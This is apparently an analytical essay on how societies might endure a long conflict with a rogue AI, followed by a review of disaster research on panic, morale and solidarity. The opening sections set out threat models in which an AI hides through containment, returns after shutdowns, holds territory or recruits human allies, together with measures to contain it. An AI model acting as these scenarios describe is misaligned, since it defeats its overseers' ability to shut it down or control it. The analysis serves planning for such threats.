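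Gruetzemacher proposes that governments use a class of containment only when the damage from the incident is roughly as great as the damage the containment would cause. Under this rule, a government would order a mass blackout only against an AI whose expected harm was comparable to the blackout's. If the blackout stopped the AI, the blackout itself would continue to do damage. It could then easily cause most of the deaths, even if ordering it was the right decision.

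How long the hardship lasts depends on the kind of failure. If several AI systems cause a crisis by reacting to each other too fast, without any of them intending harm, authorities can respond as stock exchanges do to a crash, with an automatic halt and a quick restart. If an AI is actively resisting, Gruetzemacher argues that each measure should stay in place until people have verified that the threat is gone.

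That verification is the hard part, because an AI that survives containment can return when services are restored. Lifting containment without neutralising the AI therefore "resets the clock", as Gruetzemacher puts it. People could even be worse off than at the start, because the AI may have learned from its failed attempt and they will have used up some of their supplies. A contained AI would probably keep quiet, so every week without an attack would strengthen the case for switching everything back on.

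A simple model shows how much depends on neutralisation. Its numbers are purely illustrative. Suppose that each restoration fails with probability *r*, in which case the AI returns and forces another shutdown. There is always a first shutdown. A second follows with probability *r*, a third with probability *r*², and so on. The expected number of shutdowns is therefore

1 + *r* + *r*² + *r*³ + … = 1/(1 − *r*).

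If each shutdown lasts three weeks and *r* is 0.3, people can expect about 1.4 shutdowns, or about 4 weeks without services. If *r* is 0.8, they can expect five shutdowns, or 15 weeks. Some societies would do much worse than average. With *r* at 0.8, there is an 11% chance of more than ten shutdowns, or at least 33 weeks without services.

A longer shutdown can thus reduce the total time without services. If six weeks gave engineers enough time to bring *r* down from 0.8 to 0.3, the expected total would fall from 15 weeks to about 9. This total doesn't account for how the weeks are spaced, which matters because hospitals and households can restock between short shutdowns but not during a long one. *r* would also change over time, falling if engineers learned to find the AI's hiding places and rising if the AI learned faster than they did.

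Gruetzemacher also considers leaving some containment measures in place indefinitely. Authorities might restore electricity but keep networks and consumer devices disconnected, or replace the equipment. People would have lights and refrigeration but no online payments, and firms would have to schedule deliveries without the systems they normally use. He doubts that any government would accept this unless the damage were already close to existential.

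### Could a global shutdown work?

Vermeer, who also led RAND's study of whether AI could cause human extinction, examined three last resorts against a rogue AI that has already spread around the world. He chose options that the United States might be able to carry out alone and at short notice: an electromagnetic pulse from nuclear weapons detonated in space, a shutdown of the global internet, and specialised AI tools to fight the rogue AI. He concluded that none is likely to be reliable.

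The pulse would be the most destructive option. It could cripple electricity grids and other infrastructure, but ordinary buildings partly shield the equipment inside, and the only way to find out how much damage a pulse would do is to set one off. In a deliberately extreme example, Vermeer estimates that covering a tenth of the world's land would take about 150 detonations. Other nuclear powers might mistake the detonations for the start of a nuclear war and retaliate. Even if they didn't, an AI might recover from backups while people lacked the power and communications they needed to fight it.

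An internet shutdown would be less violent but extremely hard to complete. Engineers designed the internet to keep working when parts of it fail, and it has few central points of control. Vermeer thinks a temporary disruption may be feasible under demanding assumptions, but that physically disconnecting the whole internet in time is impossible. Finance, public safety, traffic control and the machinery that runs factories and utilities all rely on the internet. Even a successful shutdown would only contain the AI, and people would then have to organise its removal without the internet.

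AI tools could be more selective. One kind would compete with the rogue AI for computing resources, and another would hunt it down and delete it. Both are speculative, and people might lose control of them too. Gruetzemacher thinks a hunting tool would probably need as much freedom as the AI it was hunting. He would therefore use such tools mainly for neutralisation, after containment had made the situation less urgent.

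Vermeer left out local measures, such as cutting power to particular data centres, though he thinks they would probably be better wherever people can identify the target. His pessimism therefore applies to the global last resorts, not to containment in general. Gruetzemacher was a peer reviewer of Vermeer's study and drew on it for his framework, so their agreement is weaker support than two independent findings would be.

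If Vermeer is right, a Class 1 or Class 2 shutdown would cut off networks or power in some regions while the AI kept running in others. People in the regions that shut down would bear the hardship without the full benefit.

### Open war with an AI that holds industry or territory

An AI with its own factories and power stations would no longer have to hide on people's computers. The forum post *Could a single rogue AI destroy humanity* describes a rogue AI that might turn people against each other or develop advanced technology at a secret base. In this scenario, people have made the AI's task easier by switching off every other AI that might have competed with it.

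In any such war, governments would face a painful choice about how far to rely on AI. Shutting down all capable AI systems would remove possible traitors, but also possible allies and many of the services the population used. The post suggests that relying on AI systems that only carry out simple orders might also mean losing to an opponent that acts at superhuman speed. Yet handing the whole war effort to more capable systems would require people to trust them during a war against AI. Goldstein notes that people cannot readily interpret how AI systems work internally, which makes it hard to judge an AI's intentions or strength.

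Daily life would then resemble life in other large wars, with bombardment, shortages and people fleeing their homes. Data centres and power stations in or near cities would be targets for one side or the other. While the AI still depended on their labour, civilians inside its territory might have more reliable supplies of food and electricity than people on the human side of the line.

Losing such a war would not necessarily mean extinction. *Tales of takeover in CCF world*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, compares one possible outcome with the position of Native Americans in the United States today. Humans would have clearly lost and would be poor, with little access to power, but they would have the same legal protections as everyone else and keep some self-determination. The post reports an estimate that something like this has only about a 5% chance of working. Even so, people who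 expected tolerable terms might give up sooner than those who expected to die.

### When some people side with the AI

An AI may not need to conquer territory if people give it access. Hernán Cortés defeated the Aztec Empire with the help of many thousands of its local enemies, who had their own reasons for joining him. A rogue AI could likewise offer money, weapons or technical help to people who are already fighting someone else.

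Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026), in *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk*, study civil wars, proxy wars and other conflicts outside direct war between great powers. They suggest that a government under pressure might rush to deploy an AI without enough safety work. If a long war wore down its officials and officers, it might also let AI systems take over intelligence, coordination and decisions. The confusion of the war would make it harder to notice that an AI was misbehaving, or to intervene. This could happen in many places, since they cite data showing 61 active conflicts involving states in 2024, the most since records began in 1946.

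Kempkey and colleagues call this the most speculative part of their study and put no numbers on it. Armies want systems that behave predictably, and AI-assisted monitoring might make misbehaviour easier to spot. The argument also assumes that weaker states and armed groups can get highly capable AI. That looks more plausible now that Chinese developers have released powerful models that users can run and modify on their own computers, as Small Wars Journal describes. Armed groups can also adopt new technology fast. Mexican cartels, for example, went from 5 drone attacks in 2020 to 233 in 2022, although people planned and directed those attacks.

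Kempkey and colleagues write about governments that rely on a poorly controlled AI, which is different from knowingly joining a rogue one, but in a crisis the difference could shrink quickly. If a government's air defences, payroll and hospitals all ran on an AI that other countries wanted to switch off, complying might look like surrender. Leaders might also believe that the AI was protecting them. In *Strong Artificial Intelligence*, a fictional scenario published by Marine Corps University, an American AI gains control of the country's defences in 2030 by insisting that only it can stop a Chinese rival. The two systems then destroy each other within hours, along with almost all advanced technology, and civilians are left living as people did in the seventeenth century.

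A single country that refused to cooperate could prolong the conflict for everyone else. Gruetzemacher points out that a state could manage a widely distributed AI only with help from other states or by violating their sovereignty. In the shutdown model, a refuge for the AI abroad would keep *r* high however carefully other countries cleaned their own networks. Their citizens would endure repeated shutdowns with little benefit, and would probably demand action against the refuge. An attack on it would kill people who had no say in their government's choice, and would add a war between human populations to the struggle against the AI.

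## Do people panic when disaster strikes?

A government planning for months of blackouts and attacks would have to guess how people would behave, because nobody has lived through a prolonged conflict with misaligned AI. British officials faced a similar problem in the 1930s, when they expected Germany to bomb London as soon as war began and predicted mass death and panic.

### What Britain expected

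*The Expected Consequences*, a chapter of the official history of wartime social policy (Titmuss, 1950), traces the death forecast to one small set of figures from sixteen night raids on London in 1917–18. The raids caused 1,088 casualties, and the Air Staff estimated that the aircraft had dropped 21 tons of bombs. That made 52 casualties per ton, which officials rounded to 50. In 1937 planners assumed that a German attack would last sixty days, kill 600,000 people and injure 1.2 million. At 50 casualties per ton, this implied 600 tons of bombs a day.

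The multiplier was unreliable from the start. The casualties included 130 people killed or injured by Britain's own anti-aircraft shells, and 28 from a rush to a shelter in the East End. The calculation also assumed that bombs would continue to kill and injure as many people after much of the population had fled. When officials looked for newer evidence, they picked a few raids on Barcelona in March 1938 that had caused about 72 casualties per ton. About six months later, the Home Office received figures for almost the whole Spanish war, which showed only 17 casualties per ton.

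The fear of panic had even less evidence behind it. Titmuss went through thousands of official papers and found little beyond "instinctive opinion". In 1938 eighteen mental health specialists told the Ministry of Health that psychiatric casualties might outnumber physical ones by three to one, which would have meant 3 to 4 million cases in six months. The police wanted 17,000 soldiers to control an exodus from London and prevent panic at stations. An earlier committee had suggested a police cordon around the city.

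These plans were based on a theory about crowds. Jones (2016), in *Air raids and the crowd*, describes the influence of the surgeon Wilfred Trotter, who argued that soldiers could bear danger because they belonged to disciplined groups. Trotter expected prolonged danger to turn civilians into a mob because they lacked this discipline.

### What happened in the Blitz

Germany bombed London from September 1940 to May 1941. According to Jones, 60,595 British civilians died in the whole war, about a tenth of the number that planners had expected to die in the first sixty days.

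The expected psychiatric epidemic did not happen either. In *Argument of Strain*, his chapter on morale, Titmuss reports that fewer people attended hospitals and clinics with neurotic illnesses during the raids. The suicide rate among women in 1941 was 20% below its 1934–8 average. Titmuss leaves out men because recruitment to the armed forces distorted their figures. Convictions for drunkenness fell by more than half during the war, but recruitment makes that decline harder to interpret too. In a sample of over 28,000 clinic cases from 1940–2, psychiatrists connected only about 3% with air raids.

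London kept most of its population during the Blitz. Greater London lost 17% of its population around the outbreak of war, before any bombs had fallen, and 12% of its civilians in the year that included the Blitz. In other cities, thousands of frightened people coped by walking into the countryside every evening to sleep and going back to work in the morning. This "trekking" alarmed officials, but investigators found that trekkers missed no more work than people who stayed at home, except for trekkers whose houses had been badly damaged.

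Titmuss offers some tentative reasons. Most people stayed with their families, many had useful work after years of unemployment, and those who could not stand the raids knew they were free to leave. The most common sign of psychological disturbance was bed-wetting, mainly among children separated from their parents.

Historians have challenged this account. Jones cites Angus Calder, who found evidence of fear "bordering on panic" in 1940, and Clive Ponting, who attributed the reputation of the "Blitz spirit" to propaganda and censorship. In April 1941 Tom Harrisson, a founder of the social survey group Mass-Observation, suggested that doctors were missing an epidemic because traumatised people went to bed and stayed there. A psychiatrist at Guy's Hospital in London saw more patients with physical symptoms that had no medical explanation. Titmuss himself notes that perforated stomach ulcers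 became more common when bombs fell.

Some of the official evidence came from people who had a reason to find little psychological harm. *War on fear* (Burney, 2012) reconstructs a survey of about 900 dock workers in Hull, one of the most heavily bombed cities. The anatomist Solly Zuckerman, who ran the survey, chose the workers at random, and interviewers asked about sleep, drinking, smoking and bodily symptoms instead of how afraid people felt. The design was careful for its time, but the Ministry of Pensions feared that asking about neurosis would produce it, along with claims for compensation. Zuckerman therefore promised that a proper survey would not give the impression that air raids naturally caused mental illness. The law already denied compensation for shock without a physical injury, so traumatised civilians had little reason to seek a diagnosis.

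In *Civilian Morale During the Second World War*, Jones, Woolven and colleagues (2004) re-examined the medical literature and official assessments of the time and found little evidence that admissions for formal mental illness rose appreciably. They left open whether more people developed complaints such as indigestion without an ulcer, and they agreed that civilians had little to gain from going to hospital. The critics may therefore be right about hidden distress, but such complaints are very different from the mass breakdown that the psychiatrists had forecast.

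The Blitz was also a milder test than the planners had imagined. Titmuss concedes that an attack as early and as devastating as they feared might not have refuted the planners so clearly. *Public Panic and Morale*, a later study by Jones, Woolven and colleagues, attributes part of the public's resilience to the fact that German bombers could not concentrate their attack over a wide area, so most civilians could expect to survive.

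German and Japanese civilians endured much worse under Allied bombing. The sociologist Clarke (2002) reports that the United States Strategic Bombing Survey found little chaos even then, apart from some uncontrolled flight from the Tokyo firestorm. Evidence from later wars is similar, though thinner. *Examining terror management theory in Ukraine*, which reviews earlier research, cites a study from the Persian Gulf War that found no sign that air-raid alarms caused more panic attacks, even among people with a panic disorder. According to the same paper, censors and officials may have played down the harm in the World Wars.

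### Researchers go to the disasters

After 1945 the American army had the same worry about nuclear war that the British planners had had earlier. From 1950 to 1954 it paid the National Opinion Research Center (NORC) in Chicago to find out how people behaved in peacetime disasters. Charles Fritz, who led the field team, had worked on the Strategic Bombing Survey. Atomic Skies' *Learning from the Storm* (2014) describes how the team flew to plane crashes, explosions and an earthquake, and interviewed almost 1,000 people.

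The largest study was of the tornadoes that struck White County, Arkansas, in March 1952, killing 46 people and levelling the town of Judsonia. Twenty-six researchers arrived thirteen days later. They interviewed 423 people from a representative sample of homes, for an hour and a half on average, about what they had done before, during and after the storm. The sampling mattered because earlier accounts of panic had relied heavily on newspaper stories, and reporters look for the most dramatic behaviour.

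Most people were afraid, but they did not run wildly or freeze. About a quarter of Judsonia's population, including more than half of the surviving men, began freeing and treating victims hours before outside help came. Almost everyone had heard of looting, but the researchers found only two cases of theft for serious gain, involving a cash register and a grand piano. The main difficulty was coordination. The many volunteers could not see what was happening beyond their own street, and outsiders who came to help or to look blocked the roads.

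Fritz and Eli Marks published the NORC findings in 1954. In the same year, Enrico Quarantelli, who had worked on the project as a student, used its interviews in *The Nature and Conditions of Panic*. He defined panic as an acute fear reaction in which people lose self-control and then flee without regard for others or for reason. This is much narrower than the everyday meaning. It excludes trembling, screaming or running from a burning building, but probably includes abandoning a child to get out faster.

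Quarantelli argued that people flee in panic only when they feel that they may soon be trapped, that they are powerless to deal with the danger, and that nobody will help them. They must also have some hope of escape. Quarantelli (2001) later explained in *The Sociology of Panic* that people in a sunken submarine or a collapsed mine do not panic, because they see no way out. Panic is therefore most likely when an exit is closing, such as the only door of a burning room. These conditions rarely occur together. *Common Misconceptions about Disasters* reports that the Disaster Research Center, which Quarantelli helped to found, studied more than 500 events and found that panic had very little practical importance. By this reasoning, a long power cut might frighten people badly but is unlikely to cause panic flight, because no exit is about to close.

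Reports of panic have also proved exaggerated when researchers checked them. In 1938 an American radio play presented a Martian invasion as news bulletins, and a famous study concluded that many listeners had panicked. Quarantelli points out that only 12% of the audience believed the story at all, and that the study relied on newspapers for its accounts of people fleeing wildly. A Swedish station later broadcast an invented report of an accident at the Barsebäck nuclear plant, and within an hour other media were describing widespread panic. A systematic survey found that fewer than 10% of listeners had believed the broadcast, fewer than 1% had acted on it, and nobody had fled.

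Fritz's *Disasters and Mental Health* (1996, written in 1961) tries to explain why large disasters could leave survivors mentally healthier than expected. In ordinary life, people mostly suffer in private, for different reasons, while others carry on as usual. A disaster gives everyone the same visible problem. Differences of rank matter less, strangers have an obvious reason to talk to each other, and people can see at once that their work is useful. Fritz thought this combination drew survivors together and relieved loneliness that predated the disaster. His account fits what Titmuss says about work and belonging in the Blitz, but it describes communities soon after a disaster and does not show whether their solidarity survives when the danger continues.

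### From New York to London

The attacks of 11 September 2001 came close to meeting Quarantelli's conditions. People were high up in burning towers, with only a few staircases and little information. The official study by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (2005) drew on interviews with more than 1,000 survivors. It estimated that about 17,400 people were in the two towers when the first aircraft hit, and that 87% of them got out. More than 99% of those below the floors that the aircraft struck survived. People helped injured and disabled colleagues down the stairs. Rather than fleeing at once, many delayed leaving to talk to others, make calls or collect their belongings.

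This result is less reassuring because the towers happened to be less than half full that morning, so the stairs had room for the people evacuating. The study estimated that about 14,000 people might have died if the buildings had been full, because the evacuation would have taken far longer. Nobody knows how people would have behaved if the crowd on the stairs had stopped moving.

In July 2005, bombs on three London Underground trains and a bus killed 52 people. Many passengers had to wait in dark, smoky tunnels, not knowing whether another bomb would go off. In *The Nature of Collective Resilience*, the psychologists John Drury, Chris Cocking and Stephen Reicher (2009) analysed accounts from more than 90 survivors and 56 witnesses. They found that selfish behaviour was rare and help was common, even though many people thought they might die, and that some took risks to help strangers. Many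 of the accounts came from the media, and people seldom tell a reporter that they pushed past someone who was hurt, so the study probably undercounts selfishness. The reports of help are less likely to be false, since many survivors described help they had received.

Sociologists had often explained such help by existing ties between families, friends and neighbours, but these cannot explain why commuters who had never met helped each other. Drury, Cocking and Reicher propose that an emergency can shift people from thinking of themselves mainly as individuals to thinking of themselves mainly as members of a group. Passengers in a carriage begin as strangers trying to ignore each other. The bomb gives them a common fate, so they begin to think of each other as "us", which makes it easier to help.

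The same researchers tested this explanation in *Everyone for themselves* (2009) by interviewing 21 survivors of 11 emergencies and comparing those who had identified strongly with the crowd with those who had not. The results broadly supported the ideas that shared danger can create a shared identity and that this identity makes people more likely to help. But the sample was small, and the survivors were looking back, so receiving help may have made them remember more unity. The explanation also implies that solidarity extends only to people seen as part of the group, so it could exclude neighbours seen as collaborators with the enemy.

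### When officials fear the public

Officials who expect panic may do harm by trying to prevent it. *Elites and Panic* (Clarke and Chess, 2008) distinguishes elites who fear panic, elites who cause it and elites who panic themselves. The British request for 17,000 soldiers is an example of the first. "Elite panic" usually refers to fear of public disorder that leads officials to withhold information or use force.

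When Hurricane Katrina flooded most of New Orleans in August 2005, tens of thousands of people took refuge in the Superdome stadium and the convention centre. The mayor said on national television that armed gangs were killing and raping people there, and the police chief said that babies were being raped. A few weeks later, reporters for the local *Times-Picayune* found that the authorities had recovered ten bodies from the two buildings, and that only one appeared to be a murder victim.

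By then the rumours had already affected the rescue. *Metaphors Matter* (Tierney, Bevc and Kuligowski, 2006) reports that within three days of the storm, the mayor and the governor told emergency workers to concentrate on looters while flood victims still needed rescue. The governor announced that National Guard soldiers had loaded rifles and knew how to shoot to kill. On 4 September, police officers responding to a report of gunfire shot six unarmed people on the Danziger Bridge, killing two.

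Some of what the officials said was true. People did take goods from shops, some because they were hungry and some for profit, and broken communications made rumours hard to check. Race probably also affected which rumours people believed, since most of those stranded were Black. Katrina is strong evidence that false beliefs about disorder can lead to deaths, but it is a single case, in a city with many other problems. Clarke and Chess describe their argument as "evocative, not definitive". They also use the word "panic" more loosely for officials than disaster researchers normally do for the public. The mayor, for example, did not panic by Quarantelli's definition, because he did not run away or abandon his family.

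### Shipwrecks, crushes, shops and banks

The most awkward evidence comes from shipwrecks. For *Gender, Social Norms, and Survival in Maritime Disasters* (2012), Mikael Elinder and Oscar Erixson collected records of 18 wrecks over three centuries, with more than 15,000 people on board. About 61% of the crew survived, compared with 37% of male passengers, 27% of women and 15% of children. Women and children should have had the highest survival rates if people had followed the rule of "women and children first". Women did better than men in only two of the wrecks, including the *Titanic*. Elinder and Erixson concluded that "every man for himself" describes behaviour in maritime disasters better than chivalry does.

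Unlike interviews, these records include the dead, but they do not show what anyone did. Men may have survived more often because they were stronger, could swim or wore lighter clothes, and crews knew where the boats were, so the gap could have arisen even if people cooperated. But a sinking ship meets Quarantelli's conditions unusually well, since passengers have little time, few places in the boats and no outside help. Some of the gap probably reflects selfish behaviour. Elinder and Erixson also found that captains could enforce better conduct, which suggests that leadership matters most where panic is most likely.

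Many crowd crushes that look like panic involve people who cannot move freely. At about seven people per square metre, a crowd behaves almost like a fluid, and a push at the back can crush people at the front whom those behind cannot see. Police initially blamed the fans for the Hillsborough stadium disaster of 1989, which killed 97 football supporters, but in 2016 an inquest jury found that the fans' behaviour had not contributed. In 1943, 173 people died on the stairs of the Bethnal Green shelter in London. A government inquiry blamed a loss of self-control, but a court later held the local council liable for the unsafe entrance.

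The physical explanation does not cover every crush, because some begin with a rush. Quarantelli cites studies by Norris Johnson of a nightclub fire that killed 160 people and a concert crush that killed 11. In both, most people cooperated and social rules largely held. Planners still need to prevent bottlenecks, whether or not the people in them behave badly.

Panic buying is a different problem, because demand can surge even when each household buys only a little extra. Suppose 1,000 households each buy one pack of pasta every four weeks, so that shops sell 250 packs a week. If every household decides in the same week to keep one extra pack at home, the shops need 1,250. Demand is five times normal, although nobody has bought more than two packs. In *Preparing for a Pandemic* (2021), Martin O'Connell, Áureo de Paula and Kate Smith found a similar pattern in British shopping records from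 early 2020. Demand rose mainly because more households than usual bought each product, and a few people filling their trolleys contributed much less.

Bank runs can also happen without panic. In 1983 the economists Douglas Diamond and Philip Dybvig published a model that explains why. In a simplified example, 100 depositors have each put £1 in a bank. The bank can repay all of them if they wait, but it can raise only £80 if it must sell its assets today. A depositor who expects the others to wait can safely wait too. One who expects them all to withdraw has an 80% chance of getting the money by joining the queue, and no chance by staying at home. Either expectation comes true if all the depositors share it. In March 2023 customers tried to withdraw $42 billion from Silicon Valley Bank in one day, and the bank failed.

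Stockpiling and bank runs are not panic in the narrow sense, but both could hurt a society whose payments and deliveries were already failing. Calling people irrational would not help much, because each of them may be making a reasonable choice. A credible promise that the shelves will be full tomorrow, or that the government will guarantee deposits, changes that choice.

### Does the definition make the claim too easy?

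A critic could complain that disaster researchers define panic so narrowly that almost nothing counts. Running from a fire is excluded because it is rational, and holding a friend's hand on the way out is excluded because it is social. Under a strict enough definition, "people rarely panic" would be true however people behaved.

Much of the evidence does not depend on how researchers define panic. They can count how many people in Judsonia helped with rescues, how many Swedish listeners fled and how many Londoners went to psychiatric clinics. Those numbers contradict officials' predictions of mobs, looting and mental breakdown. If researchers called every frightened person panicked, panic would be common, but it would no longer be a reason for a government to send soldiers instead of food.

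Some researchers accept the complaint and want to drop the term "panic". Quarantelli reports their argument that other concepts would describe the same behaviour better, and he thought the term might eventually disappear from this branch of sociology. As one alternative, Mawson (2005) argues that people in danger mainly seek familiar people and places, and that flight is often part of this search. On this view, a father who runs back into a burning building to find his son is acting similarly to a crowd that heads for the door it came in by. Both actions may be dangerous, but neither involves ignoring other people.

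In the review *Panic Flight in the Social Sciences of Disasters*, Aguirre (2025) prefers to keep the concept of panic and compare its meanings, which range from medical panic attacks to campaigns against feared minorities. He finds that most social science on evacuations supports the view that people act rationally and help each other. A minority of engineers and computer scientists still model crowds as irrational herds, and Aguirre wants them to work with social scientists. He also notes that there are too few rigorous comparative studies.

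There is therefore good evidence that most people do not panic in sudden disasters, and officials should not plan as if they will. The evidence is much weaker on slow harm to health, and it gives little reassurance about runs on shops and banks. Most of the disasters also had an end that survivors could see, as in Judsonia, where the tornado had passed before the digging began.

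## Does solidarity last when the danger goes on for months or years?

Solidarity usually weakens when a danger goes on, but it rarely collapses into the disorder that officials fear. Neighbours who help each other in the first days after a tornado may be tired, short of money and arguing about who is to blame months later. Social cohesion, which is people's trust in each other and in their institutions and their willingness to cooperate with both, can therefore decline without anyone panicking.

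### How help runs out

The psychologists Krzysztof Kaniasty and Fran Norris, who study survivors of floods and hurricanes, distinguish the help people receive from the help they believe they could get. Received help usually rises sharply after a disaster, but expected help often falls because friends have moved away, relatives' homes are damaged too, and people who gave freely in the first weeks have run out of money or patience.

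Kaniasty and Norris tested this idea in *A test of the social support deterioration model*. Interviewers for a statewide survey had happened to speak to 222 older adults before a severe flood, and they returned to them twice afterwards. The flood made people more depressed partly because it reduced their social contacts and the help they expected from friends and neighbours. Expected help from relatives did not explain any of the effect. Few disaster studies have interviews from before the event, and without them researchers cannot easily tell whether support fell or was always low.

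Early help seems to slow the decline. Norris and Kaniasty (1996) studied 498 victims of Hurricane Hugo and 404 of Hurricane Andrew, up to 28 months after the storms. People who had received more help went on expecting more support, and those who expected more were less distressed. But *In search of altruistic community* (Kaniasty and Norris, 1995) found that after Hugo, Black and less educated victims received less help than white or better-educated victims who had suffered similar harm. After the 1999 floods and mudslides in Mexico, victims received little extra help even at first, and support was lowest in Teziutlán, a town with mass deaths and displacement.

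Distress can also drive people apart. Kaniasty and Norris followed 557 disaster victims in Mexico for *Longitudinal Linkages Between Perceived Social Support and Psychological Distress*. Between 6 and 12 months after the disaster, people with little support developed more symptoms of post-traumatic stress. Later, having more symptoms also led to losing support. Rebuilding houses may not restore that support. *Long-term mental health and social support in victims of disaster* found that survivors and bereaved relatives expected much less support than the general population, although they had gone home to undamaged communities.

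Each of these disasters struck once. In a prolonged conflict, new losses would come before people had recovered from earlier ones, and fewer outsiders would be free to help. Solidarity would probably decline faster, although these studies cannot show how much faster.

### When people disagree about the cause

After an earthquake, nearly everyone agrees that rescuers should dig out people trapped in the rubble, but in a riot, some people want the damage. Quarantelli and the sociologist Russell Dynes used looting to illustrate the difference. The few people who loot after a disaster usually act alone and in secret because their neighbours condemn them. In the American city riots of the 1960s, local people looted openly and in groups, and many of their neighbours approved.

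Researchers disagree about whether war and sabotage count as disasters, and according to the encyclopedia article *Disaster Research*, most would exclude deliberately caused crises. The reassuring findings on panic may therefore apply less well to a conflict in which people take different sides.

Disagreement can also divide a community after an accident. The American sociologist William Freudenburg used the term "corrosive communities" for places where a technological disaster, such as a toxic leak, leaves lasting distrust. After a leak, unlike after a tornado, people may not know who has been harmed or whether the harm is over. Some residents want more warnings, while others think the warnings are ruining their businesses. The company and its regulators have reasons to play down the damage. Freudenburg used the word "recreancy" for an institution's failure to do a job the public had trusted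 it to do. Once people suspect such a failure, reassurance from the same institution no longer settles the argument.

The standard example is the *Exxon Valdez*, an oil tanker that ran aground in Alaska's Prince William Sound in March 1989. The spill contaminated more than 1,200 miles of shoreline, according to the news programme Democracy Now! *Social Disruption and Psychological Stress in an Alaskan Fishing Community*, by Picou, Gill and colleagues, compared Cordova, a town that lived from fishing in the Sound, with Petersburg, a fishing town that the oil did not reach, and found more disruption and stress in Cordova. The clean-up added to resentment, because some residents earned large sums from Exxon contracts while others refused to work for the company.

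Lawsuits then prolonged the dispute. A jury awarded $5 billion in punitive damages in 1994, and the Supreme Court cut the sum to about $500 million in 2008. In *Disaster, Litigation, And The Corrosive Community*, Picou, Marshall and Gill (2004) used data from three and a half years after the spill to show that being a party to the lawsuits, and finding them stressful, were prominent predictors of psychological stress and of the belief that the spill had damaged the community. They concluded that litigation prevents a community from recovering promptly.

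Litigation may not be the only cause. The people who sued were often those who had lost most, and the environmental damage continued. Contexts' *The BP Disaster as an Exxon Valdez Rerun* reports that more than 20 years after the Exxon Valdez spill, the council overseeing restoration classed only 10 of 26 resources and species as recovered. Sociologists have also largely stopped drawing a sharp line between natural and technological disasters, since people can blame a government for a badly built flood wall as easily as a company for an oil spill. Uncertainty and blame therefore seem to matter more than whether the cause was natural. A long shutdown against an AI that nobody could see would involve a lot of uncertainty and blame.

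### German and Japanese morale under bombing

In a war, people at least have an obvious enemy to blame. The United States Strategic Bombing Survey tested how much this helped by interviewing thousands of German and Japanese civilians in 1945. Its findings are easy to misread because "morale" can mean at least three things: how people feel, whether they keep working, and whether they obey.

German civilians' morale fell sharply during the Second World War. The United States Strategic Bombing Survey's *The Effects of Strategic Bombing on German Morale* (1947) drew on interviews with 3,711 civilians in 34 towns and cities. From a sample of 500 interviews, psychologists and social scientists judged that 17% of Germans had low morale at the start of the war and 78% at the end. By early 1944, three-quarters thought the war was lost. Bombing made them angry, mostly with the Nazi leaders who had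 failed to protect them, but it did not stiffen their resolve.

Morale did not fall in proportion to the amount of bombing. The largest difference was between unbombed towns and lightly bombed ones. Morale in heavily bombed towns was no worse than in towns of the same size with much lighter damage. The investigators thought this was because heavy bombing made people too apathetic to resist official control, and because those with the lowest morale had often left. If the second explanation is right, the people still living in a bombed city may seem more determined than its original population was.

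Work suffered much less than morale. In September 1944 German armaments plants lost 16.6% of planned working hours, but attributed only 4.5 percentage points of that directly to air raids. Total absence approached 20% in the last months of the war. Eleven British war plants lost an average of 7.4% of hours between April and June 1941. The investigators estimated that German workers produced at least 10% less per hour, mostly because of low morale.

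The United States Strategic Bombing Survey's summary report on Europe was more positive, concluding that Germans worked efficiently for as long as they had the physical means. Given the figures on absence, this is too generous. But German factories built more tanks and armoured vehicles in December 1944 than in any other month of the war, and production across the economy fell sharply only after bombing had crippled the railways.

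Obedience lasted longest, partly because the regime enforced it with terror. In 1944 the Gestapo arrested about one in every 1,200 German adults for a political or religious offence. Of 58 industrial representatives interviewed in five heavily bombed cities, 29 mentioned worker hostility to the regime, but only 4 knew of specific acts of sabotage. After the surrender, Germans had good reason to exaggerate their earlier opposition when talking to the victors, so they may have supported the war longer than they admitted.

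Japanese confidence fell later and faster. In June 1944 about 2% of the population thought Japan would probably lose. The share rose to 10% by December, 19% by March 1945, 46% by June and 68% just before the surrender in August. By then, 64% felt personally unable to go on. Officials, managers and professionals had the lowest morale, possibly because they knew more about the military losses the government was hiding from the public.

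Hunger and disruption make Japan's wartime figures on work hard to interpret. Lost production hours rose from 20% in 1944 to more than 40% in July 1945. By then, the average diet had fallen to about 1,680 calories a day. According to the United States Strategic Bombing Survey's *The Effects of Strategic Bombing on Japanese Morale* (1947), about two in five workers admitted missing more than 14 days in 1945. The most common reason they gave was sickness, followed by the need to provide for their families. Workers with the highest morale missed the least work, but the investigators found no clear link between morale and absence among everyone else.

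Solidarity broke down in wartime Japan, but people did not revolt. They lost confidence in their leaders and in each other, and more than 8.5 million left the cities. They looked for private solutions, such as food from the black market, and did not organise against the government. Police control and habits of obedience kept most of them compliant until the emperor announced the surrender.

### Does cooperation grow only within the group?

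Cooperation can also increase after a war. Bauer, Blattman and colleagues (2016), in *Can War Foster Cooperation?*, reanalysed data from 16 studies that compared people with more and less exposure to wartime violence. Those with more exposure scored 0.07 to 0.08 standard deviations higher on a combined index of cooperation. This is a small difference, enough to move an average person from the 50th percentile to about the 53rd if scores follow a normal distribution.

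The effect was about 0.17 standard deviations for taking part in community affairs and about the same for generosity and cooperation in experimental games, but close to zero for trust. In games, the effect was about 0.25 when the other player belonged to the participant's own group, such as a village or school class, but only 0.04 when the other player was an outsider, which is too small to distinguish from no effect. Bauer and colleagues call this pattern somewhat speculative because only four estimates covered outsiders.

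The clearest example is Sierra Leone, where a civil war lasted from 1991 to 2002. In games played eight years after the violence, people who had directly experienced it were 23 percentage points less likely than those who had not to act selfishly towards someone from their own village, but they were no less selfish towards people from distant villages. A separate study found that young footballers more exposed to the war gave more to their teammates, but not to their opponents, and received more yellow and red cards.

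Tajikistan's civil war in the 1990s had a different effect because neighbours often fought each other. More than a decade later, people with more exposure to the violence showed less trust in experiments that paired them with an anonymous person from their own village. The difference was largest where the opposing sides lived side by side. People with more exposure still joined more local groups than others did, possibly because they could choose whom they met there.

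Nearly all the studies measured behaviour after the fighting had ended, which leaves a serious gap in the evidence about countries still at war. One exception tested older Israelis before, during and after the 2006 war with Hezbollah. During the war they were more willing to reward cooperation and punish unfairness, but the change was temporary. The studies also compare people within the same society, so they cannot show whether war made the whole society more cooperative. Armed groups may have targeted families who were already active in their communities, which could bias the results. Most of the studies tried to correct for this, but Bauer and colleagues accept that some bias may remain.

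### Ukraine after four years of war

In Ukraine, where the war is still going on, the Kyiv International Institute of Sociology (KIIS) regularly asks people how long they are prepared to endure it.

| Date of poll | Ready to endure "as long as necessary" |
|---|---|
| February 2024 | 73% |
| December 2024 | 57% |
| February–March 2025 | 54% |
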